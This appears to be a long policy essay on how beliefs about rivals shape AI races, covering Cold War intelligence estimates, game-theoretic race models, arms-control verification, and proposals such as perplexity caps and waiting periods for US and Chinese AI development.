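Historians and official inquiries choose to study cases that went badly wrong. If agencies made 100 estimates and got 80 right, but later writers discussed 15 of the wrong ones and only five of the right ones, three-quarters of the cases they discussed would be failures. The American agencies were about right on the range of the first Soviet ICBM, the number of medium-range missiles in 1961 and the slowdown of the Soviet economy, but few people remember these successes.

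Selection can also favour successes. The Butler committee examined British intelligence on Libya, Iran, North Korea and the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology, and found that all four cases were successes. In the extracts printed in The Independent's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004), it admitted that this was partly inevitable. It had chosen programmes it could discuss in public, which was possible because intelligence had helped to expose them.

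Studying only failures also makes it hard to identify causes. Analysts who underestimated Soviet missiles in the 1960s relied on old assumptions, but analysts who get things right do the same. Jervis suspects that successful estimates involve just as much agreement and mutual reinforcement as failed ones. To show that a habit such as mirror-imaging causes errors, researchers would have to find it more often in bad estimates than in good ones, and they have studied the good ones far less.

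The cases are not independent either. The surprise of 1949 made analysts wary of assuming Soviet restraint in 1956, the bomber forecast may have supplied the number for the missile forecast, and the low estimates of the 1960s led to Team B. Several people and agencies also recur across the cases. The eight cases in the table therefore provide fewer than eight independent tests of any theory about why estimates fail.

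The Chinese cases add a problem that the Soviet ones did not have, because AI capability has no unit that everyone can count. In 1961 anyone with a good photograph could count the launchers at a site and get the same answer, whereas DeepSeek and CAISI could both test V4 and still disagreed about how far behind it was. Chips are easier to count, for those who can find them, but a company's stock of chips shows how much computing it can do, not how well its engineers use it. Historians could eventually say by how much the CIA had overestimated the Soviet missile force, but they may never be able to do the same for the forecasts of Kimi K3, because the answer will still depend on which tests they choose.

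## How beliefs about a rival change an AI race

A government that thinks a rival is close behind may skip safety tests it would otherwise run. Economists and political scientists study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Accurate knowledge of a rival makes a race safer in some of their models and more dangerous in others.

### Trading safety for speed

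*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later ones build on. Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability *s*, that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

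A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when

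*s* = Δ / *e*

A more careful leader would tempt the follower to overtake, and a less careful one would run a needless risk. If Δ is larger than *e*, the leader can choose complete safety. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing its choice alone.

Armstrong and his co-authors also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't even know that. The table applies their formulas to two teams. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

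| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Surprisingly, complete ignorance is always safest. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead cannot tell whether cutting corners will change who wins, but it knows that doing so makes its own AI more dangerous if it wins.

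This ignorance goes much further than ordinary secrecy, however, because a closed rival still knows its own capability. It is therefore more useful to compare teams that know only their own capability with teams that also know their rival's. In the model, the effect of this openness depends on the enmity between teams and the range of capability. Openness raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent when enmity is high and the range is wide, but cuts it from 56 to 42 per cent when enmity is lower and the range is narrower.

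When teams keep their capabilities secret, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. Two strong teams will also take large risks if capabilities are public and they discover they are closely matched.

### A leader who thinks the race is close

Teams in this model may lack information, but they never hold false beliefs. The Cold War cases involved false beliefs, so the following illustration adds one to the model.

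In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6. If the leader knows this, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If it wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 per cent. The leader gains nothing from the added risk, because it would also have won at the higher safety level.

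| Enmity | Disaster risk if the leader knows its lead is 0.6 | If it believes its lead is 0.1 | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 50 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 87.5% | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 80% | 80 |

The mistake does more harm when enmity is lower, because a well-informed leader would then be much safer. This matters for proposals to reduce enmity, such as the pledge studied in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), under which AI companies would give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives half its prize to causes that its rivals value as much as winning, effective enmity falls by half. In the example above, a fall from 1 to 0.5 removes all the risk from a well-informed leader but lowers the risk from a mistaken one only from 90 to 80 per cent.

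A leader can also underestimate its rival. Suppose it is ahead by only 0.1 but believes it is ahead by 0.6, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6. A follower that sees this can win with a safety level just below 0.5. The leader then loses the race, but the risk of disaster is about 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if it had known its true lead. In this simple version, underestimating a rival mainly hurts the leader, rather than endangering everyone as overestimating does. In a longer race, a leader that saw a rival pass it might start cutting corners too.

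### When disclosure calms a race

Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the highest score always wins. In real research a weaker team sometimes gets lucky, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for this. In their model, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

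The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. A state with a score advantage of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 10, and 99 per cent if *m* is 50.

Revealing capabilities has two effects in this model. States that find they are far apart compete less, because the leader will probably win anyway. States that find they are close cut corners to get ahead. The first effect is stronger when decisiveness is low, so disclosure then makes the race safer. The second can be stronger when decisiveness and enmity are both high and capabilities vary widely. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, disclosure became the more dangerous condition once decisiveness (*m*) passed about 6, where a state with a score advantage of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

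When luck helps decide who wins the race, states gain less from cutting corners. The reduction is largest for states that know they are evenly matched, because without luck a small gain in score would decide their race. Secrecy weakens this effect, because a state that knows it is weak can't tell how strong its rival is and so still has a reason to gamble.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps most in new fields, where research is unpredictable, and that secrecy may be safer near the end of a race. This conclusion is hard to apply because the states in their model all know how decisive the race is. In a real race, a government that wrongly believes the race is nearly over could reject disclosure when it would help.

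In one version of the same model, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so both are less careful, whatever they know about each other. This version probably describes AI better, because several companies run powerful models at once.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe look more closely at the follower in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, states can wait to use a technology until they have learned to use it safely. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly close, it risks using the technology before it is safe. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

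This contradicts the simpler model, in which a tie is the most dangerous position. The results differ because a state that can wait has something to lose by rushing, and a state that has caught up can compete without gambling. Both models imply that a bitter rival slightly behind is dangerous, but they differ on whether helping it catch up would reduce or increase the danger.

Stafford and his co-authors also find that making a technology safer can encourage states to use it sooner or more recklessly, which may cancel some or all of the benefit.

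### Seeing a rival slow down

A company deciding whether to stop needs to know whether its rival will stop too, which is a separate question from how far the rival has got. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Better technology earns more money, but advancing it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. At some point, the extra profit from continuing no longer makes up for the risk.

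If each company sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where one can stop knowing that the other will then want to stop too. Competition still makes the race more dangerous, but only up to that limit. With one set of values from the paper, a company whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9 units of development, and two competitors would stop by about 3.5.

If news that one company has stopped takes long enough to reach the other, both may keep racing until disaster strikes, because the first to stop would lose ground for a long time before the other responded. With faster news they do stop, and their maximum expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay.

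The companies also need some trust in each other, because both will race to disaster if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop. At a middling level of trust, somewhat faster news can make an early stop harder, since each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. With even faster news, stopping first becomes safe again. A small improvement in transparency could therefore do harm even where a large one would help.

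A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), applies similar reasoning to the unreleased models that AI companies use internally. The economists assume that companies can slow down and speed up again, while safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, which is lower than the full-speed development rate of 1. Companies avoid all risk if they keep level with safety research, a strategy the economists call pacing.

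Suppose each company sees the other's models only after a delay of *L*. A company that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If *g* is one half, a six-month delay gives the secret racer a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and a one-year delay gives a lead worth six.

Whether this temptation ruins pacing depends on how dangerous racing is:

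- If the danger is low, the companies will not keep pacing, however quickly they see each other's models.
- If it is intermediate, pacing can last only when the delay is below a critical length.
- If it is high, pacing can last whatever the delay.

Mutual racing remains a possible equilibrium in all of these cases, so better visibility allows restraint but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as METR's, could shorten the delay.

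Both papers assume that the companies know how dangerous the technology is. If one company thinks the danger is low and the other thinks it is high, each may understand the other's position perfectly and still fail to slow down. The economists wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Warnings that speed up a rival

A company that publishes evidence of a danger also reveals something about its own progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders repair the flaws, but competitors also learned from it that such a model was possible.

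*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Haotian Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a hazard and a rival that then decides whether to speed up. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning suggests that the sender is ahead. The rival also learns that rushing is riskier than it had thought. It speeds up only if the news about the sender's progress outweighs the news about danger.

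Suppose that 60 per cent of laboratories with such a finding are advanced, and that the rival wants to speed up only if it thinks the laboratory giving the warning has at least a 40 per cent chance of being advanced. If every warning made the rival speed up, many advanced laboratories would keep quiet to protect their lead. Advanced laboratories might then give fewer than 40 per cent of the warnings, so speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the rival therefore speeds up after some warnings and ignores others.

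In this model, paying laboratories to publish warnings speeds up the race. More laboratories report, and the rival responds to a larger share of the reports. The rival's belief about the average sender stays the same, so an observer who checked only the quality of the warnings would not notice that the race had sped up.

Warnings can still be worthwhile. A laboratory that warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too will do so only when the expected safety benefit exceeds the added danger from a faster rival. Ding shows that such warnings lower the expected risk of an accident. Warnings made for money or publicity may not.

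The result also depends on the lead being small enough for the rival to close. News of a larger lead would discourage the rival instead. Public records do not show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. So AI companies do sometimes respond to hints of a rival's progress, at least when the prize is prestige.

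### Testing the models on people and history

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe and moved one step or chose Unsafe and moved one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's chance of a setback at the end. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

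The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people who disliked risk would choose Safe more often. The results supported neither prediction. In further analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent had done so.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant, and it was not significant in another version of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction. Players knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were, so the experiment did not test what people do when they misjudge an opponent's position.

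Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their model with several Cold War races. They treat the missile gap as a race under secrecy, in which the United States built quickly because it thought it was far behind, and suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. They treat the space race as a close contest under public information, in which Sputnik spurred the Americans on.

The two races are hard to separate because Sputnik fed the belief in a missile gap. The missile case also involved a false belief, which the model does not allow for. The quick American reply to Sputnik used a rocket the Army already had, so it is weak evidence of a sprint.

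Overestimates of Germany and later of the Soviet Union encouraged the United States to rush its own weapons programs. Albert Einstein said after the war that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". The belief in a bomber gap, a supposed Soviet lead in bombers, had less effect because Eisenhower had the U-2 photographs.

Correcting a mistaken belief about a rival did not reliably end the programme it had prompted. The Manhattan Project continued after the Alsos mission found that Germany was not close to a bomb, and it tested its own two months after Germany surrendered. The Minuteman build-up continued after US estimates of Soviet missiles fell in 1961. By then each programme had other purposes, as well as workers, factories and political support. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the nuclear age, attributes the failure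 of early plans for international control of nuclear weapons to American lack of interest as well as Stalin's distrust. A better estimate of the Soviet programme would not necessarily have changed either.

These cases are less useful for testing whether states cut corners on safety, because a state can build more missiles without building them carelessly. In the best example, the Manhattan Project went ahead despite some remaining worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, as the physicist Edward Teller had feared. But his colleagues had first calculated that this was very unlikely, so even this case is weak evidence of recklessness.

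Underestimates have had less consistent effects. Americans paid little attention to the Soviet atomic program before its first test in 1949, which looks like complacency, but the shock of the test may have made the eventual response larger. A belief about a foreign rival can slow a race only if that rival is the main reason for the race. Before DeepSeek released R1, many Americans thought China was years behind in AI, but American AI companies were already spending heavily to compete with each other.

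### Whether the United States and China are in the same race

All of these models assume that the competitors want the same prize. Some American politicians and executives say that the United States and China are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as the most capable people, or towards superintelligence, which would far exceed them. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

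*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes both statements but argues that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". A June 2026 Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, also treats the two countries as having different AI strategies. A government that mainly wants its factories, hospitals and offices to use AI can be a serious economic competitor without trying to reach superintelligence first.

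The main evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports the American Enterprise Institute's argument against a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute points out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. It concludes that China would gain an enormous advantage if only the United States stopped.

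Wu's plan is good evidence that at least one large Chinese company, Alibaba, wants to build superintelligence, but weaker evidence about what the government wants. American analysts once mistook Soviet scientists' proposals for a computer network for state policy. Alibaba has far more money and independence than those scientists had, so its plans are more likely to go ahead. But it also sells computing services, and the same data centres could serve ordinary customers or train a superintelligence, so its spending alone cannot show which aim matters more.

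How cautious the United States can be depends partly on whether China is racing for superintelligence. In the worked example, a leader that wrongly thinks its rival is close gives up safety for no gain. A leader that wrongly thinks its rival has the same goal makes the same mistake, even if it has measured the rival's models correctly. But if China is racing for superintelligence, an American government that assumed otherwise might lose a lead it could have kept.

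Rendall and colleagues also warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears. If American leaders say that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, Chinese leaders have a reason to try to build it, or at least to stop the United States from building it alone. Americans could then take the Chinese effort as proof that they were right. In the models' terms, such talk raises enmity and the apparent value of winning, either of which makes both sides less careful.

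Khrushchev's boasts about missiles show that talk can intensify a race when the other side cannot check it, although real Soviet launches had already caused alarm. American chip controls and Chinese model releases would also cause rivalry even if nobody called it a race. Talk is more likely to change what the rivals compete for than to start the competition.

The two governments might also decide that winning is not worth the danger. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can race towards superintelligence, with an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the states are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. Between these extremes, each may pause only if it trusts the other to pause too, or a cautious leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it.

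The philosophers who built this model think that fear of losing control of AI is growing, which would make a joint pause more likely. They cite open letters from researchers and polls of the American public, but these are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe. Even if both governments came to fear catastrophe more than defeat, each could still race because it did not know the other had changed its mind.

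## What rivals must see to accept mutual limits

Even when two governments both want to slow an arms race, each has to know whether the other is complying. A government may refuse a freeze because it overestimates its rival and expects to be stuck in second place, or because it underestimates its rival and sees no need for one. Inspection can correct both mistakes, but it also exposes secrets, and a state may fear that exposure more than the race if it is weaker than its rivals believe.

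### Open Skies

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military information and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The plan became known as Open Skies. That evening he explained it to Nikita Khrushchev, by then the dominant Soviet leader. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, recorded in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) that the Soviet reaction was "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only let each country's intelligence service confirm the fragments it already had, and that the way to ease tension was to reduce armaments. Eisenhower replied that such knowledge would reassure both sides against a surprise attack.

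Western negotiators suspected that the Soviet Union was hiding something very dangerous. Khrushchev's son Sergei, writing in American Heritage's *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, says that the secret was "that they had nothing to hide". His father worried that Western leaders might launch a nuclear first strike if they discovered Soviet weakness. To promote Open Skies, Eisenhower had given Khrushchev a brochure of photographs taken from six miles up, detailed enough to show a man reading a newspaper in his courtyard. The brochure instead convinced Khrushchev that he must keep American aircraft out.

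Sergei Khrushchev wrote long after the event and may have wanted to protect his father's reputation, but Nikita Khrushchev gave the same explanation in retirement. He recalled that he and his defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, had been willing in principle to accept inspections and flights near the Soviet borders. They would not let inspectors travel all over the country because the inspectors would have discovered its weakness, which might have encouraged an attack. By the time he retired, he thought the Soviet Union had enough missiles to drop the objection.

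Bohlen's record cannot settle the matter, since Khrushchev would hardly have admitted weakness to Eisenhower. The Soviet counter-proposal fits the family's account fairly well. Moscow suggested control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where observers could have warned of an army gathering for an attack but would have seen much less of the country than a camera overhead. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, Soviet officials at first accepted aerial photography as a distant part of disarmament, then said the two were unrelated.

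The Soviet Union had reasons for secrecy besides weakness, since it kept refusing most inspections on its soil until the mid-1980s, long after it had caught up in ICBMs. In 1963, American arms control officials thought Soviet leaders mainly feared giving away targets and also disliked letting officials they did not control onto Soviet territory. The Soviet Union did accept inspections in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, but it had no military secrets in Antarctica.

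Secrecy may have made Soviet leaders feel safer, but it also left the United States arming against hundreds of bombers that did not exist. In 1955, photographs would have shown very few Bisons, bombers whose numbers American analysts were beginning to overestimate. The U-2's pictures of 1956 did not end that error by themselves, but regular flights with Soviet consent would have covered more bases, and their pictures could have been published.

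### When inspection makes a deal possible

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model in which one state could arm in secret and another could respond by attacking or by arming too. Both would be better off with an agreement that avoided the expense of an arms race and the damage of war. The agreement must make the second state likely enough to detect cheating (the transparency requirement) without revealing so much that it would rather attack or outbuild the first than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

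Leaving out a discount for later payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the agreement, which a cheating state loses if caught. *G* is how much better it is to have the new weapon than to be caught without it, and *k* is the cost of trying. *λ* is on the left because the other state also discovers the cheating when the weapon appears.

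Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the other state must have at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 5 per cent, a 16 per cent chance of detection is enough, but if it is 15 per cent, the other state needs a 76 per cent chance. States therefore need to watch each other much more closely when they limit something a cheat could build quickly.

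If satellites and spies can provide the required chance of detection, the two states can make a "closed" deal, without inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, in which the first state cooperates with inspection. If the required chance is 44 per cent, but the first state cannot safely allow inspections that would give more than a 30 per cent chance, no agreement is possible, although both states want one.

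In the model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspectors also pick up other information, which can prevent an agreement. They learn more of it when they have to search many places for something small or something that resembles ordinary civilian equipment. They also learn more in a closed state, which has more to hide, and at sites that contain other secrets.

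The main powers' arms talks between the world wars fit this pattern. The Washington and London naval treaties limited battleships without any inspection, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily spot one. The powers could not agree to limit aircraft, because factories could switch from commercial planes to bombers. Inspectors might have solved that problem, but Britain, though a democracy, used secrecy to hide its weakness much as Khrushchev later did. It did not want inspectors to see how low its military stocks had fallen, a shortage the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". British leaders feared that if France saw the shortage, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

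Coe and Vaynman also apply the model to Iraq, where the office that had hidden banned weapons was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspectors could not examine one activity without learning about the other, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. They think this danger to Saddam explains Iraq's obstruction better than a wish to keep Iran uncertain about Iraq's weapons, though he may have had both motives.

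The model allows for monitors who sometimes miss cheating but not for false alarms, which matter a good deal in these cases. American analysts, for example, wrongly took Iraq's aluminium tubes as evidence of cheating. If false alarms are common, a state that complies fully may still be punished, so it gains less by complying. More inspection would help only if it also helped monitors recognise harmless activity.

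### Counting launchers from space

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at their existing numbers, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused the inspectors. American officials privately had doubts about inspections too, since Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads.

Eight years later the two governments signed the SALT I agreements, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. An interim agreement froze the number of ICBM launchers and limited missile submarines for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two missile defence sites with 100 launchers each. Each side would verify compliance through "national technical means", its own satellites and other sensors, rather than through inspectors. Both agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring or deliberately concealing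 weapons from it.

Those clauses turned an existing practice into law. Both countries had been flying reconnaissance satellites since the early 1960s, and neither had tried to shoot down the other's. American Heritage describes this as accepting Open Skies without a formal agreement. Satellites photographed the whole Soviet Union, as Khrushchev had feared, but by then it could strike back.

The negotiators also changed what they were limiting. The 1964 proposals covered missiles, which a country can store under a roof, while the 1972 agreement covered launchers, because satellites could count silos and submarines. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance with making the agreement possible. This can only be part of the explanation, since Corona had already helped to end the missile gap in 1961, three years before the freeze proposal failed. Rough equality also made the 1972 agreement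 acceptable. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, but by 1972 it had more ICBM launchers than the United States.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not need to share a purpose to agree on limits. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes agreements aimed at disarmament, stability or an advantage over the rival, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three aims at once in the ABM Treaty.

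Satellites let each side count the other's launchers reliably, but could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Both countries kept within SALT I's launcher limits and competed instead by fitting their missiles with several warheads each, which the agreement did not limit.

Mobile missiles were a harder problem, because they could move at night and satellites might miss them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials later concluded they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors could have visited factories working on stealth aircraft. Negotiators settled on narrower inspections for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. At the one Soviet plant Americans would monitor, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type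 without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The sensor addressed the security problem well, but Soviet politics had also changed. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and his colleagues decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that such political changes can make arms control possible. When a new leader makes a rival less predictable, states that have long expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. On this view, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed partly because they had become less sure about each other.

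### What can be seen of a rival's AI

Governments considering limits on AI face the same choice between counting what is visible and inspecting what is hidden. The table shows whether estimates of each quantity are likely to be too high or too low, based on the Chinese cases and American companies' disclosures.

| Quantity | What a rival can observe | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power | Buildings, cooling equipment, electricity supply | Small for working sites, too high for announced ones |
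| Chips | Recorded sales, some rented computing | Too low if the owner has a reason to hide them |
| Released models | Answers, and the parameters of open-weight models | Small, but too high if based on the developer's own benchmarks |
| Algorithms | Published papers, efficiency of released models | Too low |
| Internal models | Leaks and evaluators' reports | Too low if judged by public models, too high if judged by rumour |
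| Pace of automated research | Figures that companies choose to publish | Too low |

A data centre for training the largest models uses as much electricity as a city and takes many months to build. This makes it the closest thing in AI to a battleship or a missile silo, which rivals can see from a distance. But a photograph cannot show what the chips inside are doing, and a site that serves ordinary customers this month could train a new model the next. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military use without losing its civilian benefits. The dilemma is particularly hard with AI because the same model can do both military and civilian work.

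Announced sites are less reliable evidence because companies have reasons to exaggerate their plans to investors. A rival that counts every announcement will repeat the mistake American analysts made with the Soviet computer network.

Chips alone are also a poor guide to capability. If training keeps becoming four to ten times more efficient each year, the range that Patel and colleagues cited, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 to 25,000 next year, and perhaps 1,000 to 6,000 the year after. A fixed limit on chips would permit steadily better models, and the smallest forbidden data centre would become harder to find. A count of chips would miss more efficient use of computing, which seems to account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research, according to a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

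The pace of research is hardest to see from outside. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that prediction error had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast, since February 2026. Anyone who had projected the earlier rate forward would have badly underestimated OpenAI's progress, and outsiders could not have corrected the estimate until OpenAI released the measurements. However, the new rate is based on only a few months of models, so projecting it forward could overestimate progress.

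### Deterrence by sabotage

Some proposals depend on knowledge that rivals would have to gather themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would hold back from dangerous AI projects because they expected rivals to sabotage the work. This would require neither a treaty nor trust between rivals.

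Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that a similar arrangement would be stable only if states could see much of each other's projects and easily interfere with them. Both conditions probably hold while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they might not last. Security at the laboratories would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to get in. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI. Their objection is sound even though they have a rival proposal to defend.

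The history of overestimates strengthens the objection to an arrangement in which governments attack rivals that seem close to a dangerous breakthrough. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of being that close in a given year. An intelligence agency would notice 90 per cent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Only about a third of its alarms would be genuine, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that wasn't close to a breakthrough. The false alarm over the missile gap led to extra spending, but under this arrangement a false alarm could start a war.

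### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but say that people must make deliberate choices about superintelligence. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is about right if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if someone independent judges them.

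OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as the yardstick. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity. Each company would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

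Four days later, Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he had three objections to using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because developers measure it before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. It is also easy to game. Finally, a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

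This last objection describes what happened after SALT I, when the superpowers stopped adding launchers and added warheads. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the effect. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, general capability has risen about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about two years under a cap. Ivanov's margin of error runs from 16 months to almost three years, and he cautions that the result may not carry over. Companies under a cap would concentrate on the methods it didn't restrict, so the true slowdown could be smaller.

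Checking a cap would also be difficult. OpenAI measured its models on private code, so competitors cannot repeat the test. A company near the limit would want to look less capable than it was, and could submit an older model or keep quiet about its best one. Outsiders can calculate the perplexity of open-weight models, as Ivanov did, so the Chinese companies would be easier to check than the American ones, at least for the models they release.

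Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. The disclosure showed that OpenAI was moving quickly, which could encourage a competitor to speed up.

### Waiting periods, evaluators and talks

Dario Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) relies less on a single measurement. He proposed US legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

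The plan would regulate only American companies, so regulators could enforce it without knowing anything about China. But Congress would probably want to know how much of the American lead a wait would use up. If the United States is six to eight months ahead, as CAISI's tests suggested, a wait of two to three months would use up a quarter to half of its lead. If the lead is only two or three months, one wait could use up all of it. The government's estimate of China's progress could therefore determine whether Congress passes the plan.

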